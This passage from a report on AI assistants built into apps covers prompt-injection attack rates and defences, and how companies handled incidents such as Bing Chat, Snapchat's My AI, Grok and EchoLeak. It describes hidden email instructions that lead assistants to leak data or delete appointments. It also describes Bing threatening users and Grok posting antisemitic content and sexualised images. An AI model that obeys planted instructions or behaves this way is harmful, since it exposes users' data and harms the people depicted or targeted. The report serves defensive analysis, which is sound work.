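The number of tries also matters, since email costs almost nothing to send. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on that older model worked 4.7% of the time on the first try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If every try had the same independent chance, 100 tries would almost always have produced a success, so the model evidently resisted some attacks reliably and remained open to others. This is still a problem for the owner of a host app, because millions of users have the same model and an email that works on one of them may work on many.

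Companies also differ in what they publish. In 2026 VentureBeat compared their safety documents and found that Anthropic gave results for four kinds of use, including browsers. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test using known attacks. Google, which owns Gmail and Chrome, gave no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

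### Defences that make attacks less likely to work

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular kind of attack. Any defence that depends on a model's judgment is probabilistic.

A company can filter incoming content before the assistant's model acts on it. Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. Filters are fairly easy to update and to add to an existing app, but they miss unfamiliar wording, as EchoLeak showed. An instruction to a model can look like an ordinary request to a colleague, so a stricter filter would also block more legitimate mail. Early filters seem to have added little protection. In Anthropic's figures, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without the company's filter and 16.7% with it. Anthropic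 has since widened the range of attacks its filter covers.

Training the model to ignore embedded instructions seems to have helped more. On the same test, without added safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. The newer model differs in other ways too, so this training may not explain the whole drop. Usually only the model provider can do this training, and a host app's owner that switches to a cheaper model may lose the protection. Too much of this training could also make an assistant ignore instructions the user wants it to follow, such as the steps in a colleague's email.

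Another approach is to mark untrusted text. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, puts markers around outside text, inserts a special character throughout it, or converts it into a code that the model can read. The system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. This is easy to add, but the model can still ignore the rule, and the marking can make it worse at the user's task. A company also cannot completely separate trusted from untrusted text, because an email has to influence its own summary.

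Microsoft is also working on a stricter system called FIDES, based on information-flow control. In such systems, ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and applies fixed rules about what may happen to it. For example, a rule could stop an assistant from forwarding a confidential file once a stranger's email had entered its context, even if the email had fooled the model. But the rule would also block a user who wanted to send the file to that stranger.

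### Defences that limit the damage

The owner of a host app can limit what the assistant can do, and tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that this matters. According to VentureBeat, an attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical screen, as a person would, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. Safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure only to 57.1%. The settings differed in more than their tools, but an assistant that can click anything gives an attacker more options.

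Limiting how an assistant uses tools takes away some of its most useful abilities. Nassi and colleagues suggest allowing only one agent per request, or asking the user before the assistant uses several tools in a row. These limits would have stopped many of their attacks, but they would also interrupt someone who asked Gemini to read an invitation, check the calendar and reply.

Blocking outgoing links and images closes common ways of sending data out. To display an image in an answer, the browser has to request it from a server, and the address it requests can contain private data. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw of this kind, Microsoft blocked the technique and began blocking some untrusted links. Such blocking works however the attacker words the email. But users lose some useful links and pictures, and the company has to find every way data can get out,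 which Microsoft had not done before EchoLeak. Blocking links also doesn't stop hidden instructions from making an assistant delete an appointment or open a window.

### Asking the user first

An app can ask the user to approve each action that remains risky. For instance, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to press send. An attacker who manipulates the model then also has to fool the user, who may notice an unfamiliar address.

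OpenAI measured the effect of telling a model when to stop and ask. Its tests used realistic office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, which differ from hidden attacks but can lead to the same kinds of harm.

| Result in OpenAI's tests | Without confirmation policy | With confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
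| GPT-6 Astra, any harmful outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, data sent out improperly | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal, especially with purchases. It did little for the newer one, which was already more careful, and did nothing to reduce data leaks. The policy is an instruction to the model, so it works only if the model recognises when it should ask the user. An app can avoid this weakness by having ordinary code ask the user every time the assistant tries to send or buy something.

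Confirmation prompts protect users less the more often they appear. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker. The user will see a hostile request about once every 500 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. By then, pressing "yes" is likely to be a habit. Anderson and colleagues' brain scans of people viewing security warnings suggest that the habit may form quickly.

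The confirmation prompt may also hide the problem. "Send this reply to Anna?" looks fine if the user doesn't scroll down to the paragraph that the assistant added. A better prompt would show the recipient's full address and what the assistant had read before proposing the reply, but reading those details would take up some of the time users hoped to save.

Anthropic no longer relies on users to approve every step. Its Chrome assistant can now act without asking, while a classifier checks each action against the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Users can return to manual approval in the settings. Repetition doesn't make a classifier less reliable, and in Anthropic's tests the filter and action check together stopped every attack on Opus 5. But the classifier can make mistakes that no person sees, and it has to infer the user's intent from a request that may be vague.

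Nassi and colleagues recommend a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, but only as a last resort, because it makes the user responsible for stopping an attack. They also want assistants to report their actions and offer a way to reverse them. This would let a user restore a deleted appointment, but not retrieve an email that someone else has already read.

### Can the problem be solved?

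The reason for optimism is how fast the figures have improved. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic retired its original test because attacks no longer worked on its newer models, even without added safeguards. If training keeps improving, prompt injection could become like email spam, a permanent nuisance that rarely does serious harm to people with a good filter.

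Others think that companies can only contain prompt injection. Microsoft calls the risk "inherent" in the way language models work and advises developers to assume that injection will happen. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the attacks were unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Anthropic describes prompt injection as "a moving target".

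Willison (2026), commenting on an email assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempted attacks, accepts that training has made attacks much harder but still advises against using such systems where an attack could do irreversible damage. By the rule of three used earlier for My AI, 6,000 failed attacks would put the true success rate below about one in 2,000, but only if future attacks resembled those attempts, and attackers have good reason to try something different.

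For now, the case for containment is stronger than the case for better training. Even a very low success rate for attacks is little assurance when the attacker chooses the method, can repeat it easily and needs to succeed only once. Better training is still worthwhile because it makes attacks harder and catches harms that containment misses, such as false summaries.

The disagreement matters most for features that run on their own when a message arrives. Nassi and colleagues warned about such features in 2025, giving Apple's notification summaries as an example. If a sender delivers 15 emails overnight, an automatic feature will process them all before the user wakes up. The Gemini and EchoLeak attacks, by contrast, required the user to ask the assistant a question.

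Someone who believes the problem of hidden instructions is nearly solved might let an automatic email feature search the mailbox and update the calendar as each message comes in. This would be convenient, since the feature could reschedule a meeting because of a flight delay before the user had read about it. Someone more concerned with limiting the damage from an attack would let the feature read only one message at a time and produce plain text, with no tools, links, images or long-term memory. A hostile email could still cause a false summary, but it couldn't be used to steal other emails.

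Those limits barely reduce the usefulness of a summary feature. They are harder to apply to a feature that answers mail automatically, because it has to send messages to work. A company could let it reply only to the sender, using only that sender's messages and a fixed set of public information such as opening hours. A stranger who tricked it would then learn nothing private, but the feature couldn't check the user's calendar to suggest a meeting time.

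## How companies handle incidents

Even an assistant that only tells customers a company's opening hours can get them wrong, so every company needs a way to handle faults after release. The stages of this work often overlap. Someone has to detect the fault, and the company has to acknowledge it. Staff then contain it by stopping further harm, often crudely, such as by switching the feature off. Repair, which removes the cause, usually takes longer. The company may also notify the people affected, give them a remedy such as a correction or a refund, and publish an explanation.

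Companies can easily skip those last three steps because most users stop asking about a feature once it works again, and the people it harmed may never have used it.

### What embedding changes

If an assistant runs on the company's servers, staff can switch it off for everyone within minutes, even if users don't update their apps. Features that run on users' devices are harder to stop. Apple suspended its news summaries through a software update, so phones without the update could keep producing them.

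Central control also spreads faults. A new system prompt reaches all users at once unless the company releases it in steps, and a bad one can cause thousands of harmful answers before anyone reports a problem.

Users tend to report a strange answer wherever they report other problems with the host app. A help desk that mostly deals with passwords and bills may not know which team runs the assistant. It may also fail to reproduce the answer, because the model writes a different one each time. A stored copy of the conversation would help by showing staff the original answer.

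Delays can also arise when the host app and the model belong to different companies. If Snapchat's My AI suddenly gave worse answers, the cause could be a change to OpenAI's model or to Snap's system prompt. Each company could check only its own part, and either might wait for the other to find the fault. Outsiders rarely learn whether this has happened, since companies seldom publish the internal history of an incident.

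### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft added a chat mode to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. It began as a limited preview with a waiting list. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It told one user that the year was still 2022. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it said it loved him and insisted that he didn't love his wife.

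The chatbot's connection to a search engine seems to have made some of this worse. Marvin von Hagen, a student, had published the chatbot's hidden instructions, which used the internal code name Sydney. When he later asked the chatbot about himself, it found his post on the web and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Coverage of earlier hostile conversations could enter the context of new ones in the same way.

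On 15 February Microsoft wrote on its Bing blog that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and lead it to respond in a tone the company hadn't intended. Two days later it limited people to five turns (a question and its answer) per conversation and 50 per day. Microsoft said most people found what they wanted within five turns.

Microsoft's cap on conversation length was a sensible way to contain the problem. A model's earlier replies are part of its context, so one hostile reply makes another more likely, and starting a new conversation clears that context. Microsoft could impose the cap without knowing why the model had turned hostile. But the cap also cut off people who were having long, useful conversations, and many complained that the chatbot had become useless. Microsoft began raising the limit within days and eventually allowed 30 turns per conversation.

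Microsoft was quick to impose the cap, ten days after launch, but it had an earlier warning. On 23 November 2022, 84 days before Microsoft's public acknowledgement, someone using a test version posted on the company's support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving. According to this user, the chatbot responded to a threat to report it by calling that "a useless action". Microsoft hasn't shown whether anyone working on the chatbot read the post, and such reports can easily get lost on a support forum.

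### My AI's unexplained post

On the evening of 15 August 2023, Snapchat's My AI posted a Story, a video that other users could see. Normally, only human users could post Stories (CNN, 2023). The video lasted one second and showed what some people thought was a wall. My AI also stopped answering questions and sent everyone the same message about a technical issue (PhillyVoice, 2023).

Some users were frightened when Snapchat's My AI chatbot posted its own Story. LBC's *Snapchat experiences ‘temporary outage’ as My AI chatbot posts own Story* (2023) reported that several claimed to have deleted the app. One person posted the image from the Story beside a picture of their own ceiling and asked whether My AI had photographed it.

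Snap told CNN that My AI had "experienced a temporary outage that's now resolved". Fox Business' *Snapchat users alarmed, express horror* attributed the same explanation to Snapchat's support staff. According to GadgetBlog's *Snapchat’s My AI chatbot glitched so hard it started posting Stories*, Snap also told TechCrunch that My AI had no Stories feature at the time.

An outage explains why My AI stopped replying, but not why a video appeared on its account. If My AI had no Stories feature, a staff member, other software or an intruder must have posted it. A stray test image would be harmless, but a frame from someone's camera would be a serious breach of privacy. There is no evidence that the picture came from a user's camera, and Snap could have added a sentence ruling that out.

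My AI appeared as an ordinary contact, which may have added to the alarm by leading people to mistake a fault in its account for something a person had done.

### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the assistant on X, posted public replies containing antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Its developer, xAI, said the same day that it was removing the posts. It also switched off Grok's written replies on X but left the image generator running.

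On 12 July xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior". The company said an update late on 7 July had mistakenly added old instructions to the ones Grok was using, and they stayed there for about 16 hours. Engineers found the cause by removing lines and testing the result. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reply like a human and reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to produce more extremist content in extremist threads. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault, removed the old code and promised to publish the new system prompt.

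xAI's explanation was much better than Snap's because it gave a time and a cause, and outsiders could read the new prompt. But xAI didn't explain why its tests had missed the problem, or why the update went to everyone at once. Two months earlier, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised a 24-hour monitoring team. The July fault still lasted from late evening until the following afternoon.

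The European Commission asked X about the posts in a request for information on 19 September, according to IT-Online. That was 73 days after the posts appeared.

### Sexualised images on X

X users could also reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. The press reported this as early as May 2025, but the practice spread widely in the last days of December. The research group AI Forensics analyzed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas, according to Computer Weekly. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

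Some of the pictures showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample.

A separate image editor could have made the same pictures, but having Grok built into X made the abuse easier. The photographs were already on X, the result appeared under the victim's own post, and other users could see the request and copy it. Refusing to use Grok did not protect the women in the pictures.

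Journalists who asked xAI for comment received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Grok's reply to a user's question mentioned "lapses in safeguards", and some news outlets reported this as an admission. A chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what its developer knows, since the model has no access to the findings of an internal investigation unless someone puts them into its context.

By 5 January, a spokesperson for X had said that the company removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible. X then restricted the tool in stages.

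| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could get images in Grok's public replies | Everyone could still use X's "Edit image" button and Grok's own website and app |
| 14 January | No edits on X that put real people in revealing clothes | Some verified users, and people on Grok's website and app, could still make them |
| By 19 March | Only paying subscribers could use the image tool on Grok's website and app | Subscribers could still use it |

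Requiring payment may deter some abuse, because subscribers are easier to trace, but it doesn't stop the tool from making abusive images. The January restriction on images of people in revealing clothes also applied only where such images are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

X kept closing one route to Grok's image tool while others stayed open. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said that the people shown had not consented. Similarly, Microsoft's sensitivity labels worked in some Copilot features before others. To contain a fault in an embedded assistant, staff need to list every button, app and website that leads to the assistant, and test each one after the change.

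X had also done little to prepare. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms like X to assess their risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material as "low". She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the assistant had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

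### What regulators did about Grok

The governments that blocked Grok took the fastest official action. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines that same week. All three restored access by 1 February, and Malaysia and the Philippines cited the company's new or promised safeguards. The blocks also stopped harmless uses, but they gave X a reason to act quickly.

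Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. X answered Ofcom's first questions by the 9 January deadline, but Ofcom refused a request to publish the reply. When X announced its wider restriction, Ofcom (2026) called it "a welcome development" and kept the investigation open.

Ofcom had more power to act because Grok was built into X. Britain's Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other, so it applies to Grok's pictures on X. It doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic. Ofcom (2026) therefore said in February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service.

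In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a fault in the age checks that keep children from seeing pornography. Ofcom was still gathering evidence and planned another update before the end of the year, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

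The EU opened its own case on 26 January. It covers the images and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December and may need much longer. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over other matters (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026), about two years after opening that case. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

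Canada's privacy commissioner moved faster, opening complaints against X Corp., which runs the platform, and xAI on 15 January and publishing findings 147 days later. According to *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), both companies broke privacy law, and xAI had launched the tool without proper safeguards. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the findings as a warning that developers can be accountable for misuse they should have foreseen. This accountability makes it harder for a host and a developer to blame each other.

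Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended suspending the tool until safeguards were in place. The company accepted only some of his recommendations. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* includes the quotation "These measures should've been put in place at the outset." Canada's federal privacy law doesn't let the commissioner impose a fine.

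X imposed its main restriction nine days after Ofcom first wrote to it, long before any regulator had reached a finding. Press coverage and the national blocks came in the same days, so nobody can separate their effects from that of Ofcom's letter. The people shown in the pictures have had to seek compensation in court. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June.

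### Eight incidents compared

The table also includes four incidents from earlier stages of a feature's life cycle. Intervals start at the first known report unless a cell gives another starting point.

| Incident | Who noticed | First report | Acknowledgement | Containment | What the company published | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Test user, then early users and reporters | 23 November 2022 | 15 February 2023 (84 days) | Cap on turns, 17 February (86 days) | Blog posts on causes and limits | None beyond the changes |
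| My AI's Story | Users | 15 August 2023 | Within about a day | Service restored within about a day | Short statements | None |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Users and xAI staff | 8 July 2025 | Same day | Written replies off, same day | Detailed explanation after 4 days | Apology, deleted posts |
| Grok's sexualised images | Users, victims and reporters | May 2025 | Early January 2026 (about 8 months) | Partial, from 9 January | Notices of new restrictions | Removal of illegal images |
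| Apple's news summaries | Readers and the BBC | BBC complaint, 13 December 2024 | 6 January 2025 (24 days) | News summaries suspended, 16 January (34 days) | Brief statements | None for readers or publishers |
| Copilot label failure | Business customers | 21 January 2026 | 3 February (13 days) | Repair under way by 10 February (20 days) | Service advisory | Repair only |
| EchoLeak | Security researchers | January 2025 | Public in June (about 5 months) | Repair complete in May (about 4 months) | Short security advisory | Repair only |
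| Copilot price rise | Subscribers and the ACCC | Lawsuit, 27 October 2025 | 6 November (10 days from lawsuit) | Corrected information, same default | Apology by email | Refund for those who switched plans |

These intervals don't reliably show which company responded fastest, because the "first report" was a forum post in one case and a lawsuit in another. A later starting point makes a company look faster. For example, measuring the response to the sexualised images from late December instead of May would shorten the interval from about eight months to less than two weeks. The long delay before EchoLeak was made public was also partly deliberate, since the researchers waited for the repair before publishing.

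The choice of cases matters even more. Outsiders noticed nearly all of these faults, but faults that a company catches in its own tests and quickly fixes seldom make the news. The table therefore can't show how often internal monitoring works. Microsoft appears in half the rows, perhaps because it sells many assistants and the trade press follows it closely.

Eight cases would say little about how companies respond on average, even if they had been chosen at random. Two of the eight companies stopped the problem within about a day of the first report. If the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 3% to 65%. The cases can still show what is possible. For example, xAI published a detailed explanation of the cause within four days, so a company that needs months to do the same should be able to say why.

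The table leaves out notice to the people affected because there is little to report. In the label failure, Microsoft told administrators through a service advisory. A specialist in these products who writes for Office 365 for IT Pros learned that the fault had affected his own organisation only after a reader left a comment. An employee whose confidential draft had gone into a summary was even less likely to find out.

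### What companies must report

The best-known deadline for reporting incidents comes from EU and UK data protection law, which requires a company to tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A false or insulting answer from an AI assistant doesn't count as a breach, because the law defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it.

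A model provider that handles data only on the host's behalf must report a breach to the host without undue delay. The host's 72-hour deadline for giving notice generally starts when it hears from the provider, so a slow provider can delay the notice without making the host late.

Security flaws are tracked separately in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. The list developed around software that customers had to update themselves, and companies often left out flaws they could fix on their own servers. Microsoft said in June 2024 that it would also number critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers had nothing to install. It gave EchoLeak a number under this policy.

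Microsoft's disclosure policy is voluntary and leaves out less severe flaws. In August 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman described a way to make Copilot read a file without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Korman said the company didn't assign it a CVE number or plan to tell customers, because it had rated the flaw one level below critical. Without that notice, customers who relied on the logs to reconstruct a leak might not know that entries could be missing.

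The EU's AI Act has two rules for reporting serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The first covers high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical care, and normally allows up to 15 days to report. Most assistants in consumer apps aren't high-risk, and lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. The second has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report without undue delay. A company that uses another provider's model in its software may therefore not have to report incidents.

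Six of the eight incidents appear to fall outside all of these systems. Bing's hostile conversations, Grok's antisemitic posts and Apple's false headlines were harmful text rather than security breaches. The Copilot price rise is a matter for consumer law. My AI's Story would be covered only if the picture came from a user or an intruder had broken in. The label failure is closer to being a breach, but it would fall outside the breach rules if Microsoft is right that nobody saw anything they weren't authorised to see.

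EchoLeak is the clearest exception because it received a CVE number. It probably required no breach notice, since there was no evidence that anyone had stolen data. Grok's sexualised images might have required a report under the AI Act if the model behind them was powerful enough to qualify and the harm met the Act's definition. Grok's antisemitic posts came 25 days before that reporting duty began.

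Other laws can still punish a company for these incidents, as the Grok investigations show, but a penalty years later doesn't give the public an early account of what happened. Ofcom has found one way to get regular figures from X, which promised in May 2026 to review reports of suspected hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and 85% of them within 48 hours (News4JAX, *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down*, 2026). The News International reported in October that X had met these targets in its first quarterly report. The targets aren't about Grok, but a regulator could ask for similar figures on complaints about an assistant's answers. Speed alone would be a weak measure, since a company can meet a target by rejecting complaints quickly.

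### Incident databases

Volunteers and public bodies also keep records of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database collects reports that people submit and groups those about the same event, and editors check the entries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. A company's testers can use both to look up how similar features have failed and check whether their own fail in the same way.

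The databases are much less useful for measuring how safe assistants are. Both depend heavily on the press, so they will tend to miss faults that nobody noticed or that only a small local paper covered. A famous company attracts more reports than an obscure one with the same fault. They also don't record how many people used a feature without trouble. Twenty entries for an assistant with a billion users could mean a lower rate of harm than one entry for an assistant with 10,000. A rise in entries from one year to the next might come from more faults, more users or more journalists interested in AI.

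### When to switch a feature off

Grok's image tool is an easy case for a fast shutdown. Narcity quotes Dufresne as saying it was at one point producing well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour, a rate of more than 140,000 a day. The people in the pictures gained nothing from the tool, and a pause would have prevented some harmless edits that users could make elsewhere.

Deciding whether to shut off a feature after an incident is harder when people depend on it. A blind person may use an assistant to describe pictures, and a clinic may have reorganised its work around automatic notes. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be distressed if it disappears without warning. Also, if a company shut off a feature after every alarming screenshot, pranksters could easily disrupt its service.

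Companies can reduce this conflict by making each feature easy to switch off separately. Apple suspended summaries for news apps but kept them for other apps. Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations instead of shutting them off, which preserved the short searches most people needed. Companies can also keep an app's older, non-AI function as a substitute. If a search engine stops showing generated answers, for example, users still have the ordinary results.

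Measures narrower than a full shutdown work only if staff know where the fault is. When they don't, shutting the feature down for a few hours gives them time to find it, and users who depend on the feature should at least get a message saying when to expect it back. The company also needs someone on duty at night and at weekends with the authority to turn the feature off, since faults can appear outside office hours. The faulty Grok update, for example, went out at about 11 p.m. in California.

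### How much to disclose

Publishing a full explanation of an incident helps customers and other developers, but it can also help attackers. With ordinary software, publishing a flaw early endangers everyone who hasn't installed the fix. That risk is smaller for an assistant that runs on a company's servers, because one fix can protect all users at once. The published details of EchoLeak, for example, could no longer be used against Copilot. They might still have helped someone attack a rival's assistant with similar gaps, although the rival could also use them to check its own product.

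Keeping a system prompt secret offers less protection than companies might hope. A Stanford student extracted the Bing assistant's hidden instructions the day after it launched. When xAI published Grok's prompt, it made it slightly easier to look for loopholes, but it also let outsiders check whether the company had removed the lines it blamed for the incident.

Companies should be more careful about publishing the exact wording of requests that get past an assistant's filters while those requests still work. A list of the ones that got past Grok's filters would have shown people how to make more images. X could have withheld that list and still published how many images Grok had made, which restrictions applied in each country, and how the people shown could get the pictures removed. Snap had even less reason not to explain the one-second video of a wall that appeared on My AI's Story, because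 an explanation would not have helped an attacker unless an intruder had posted the video.
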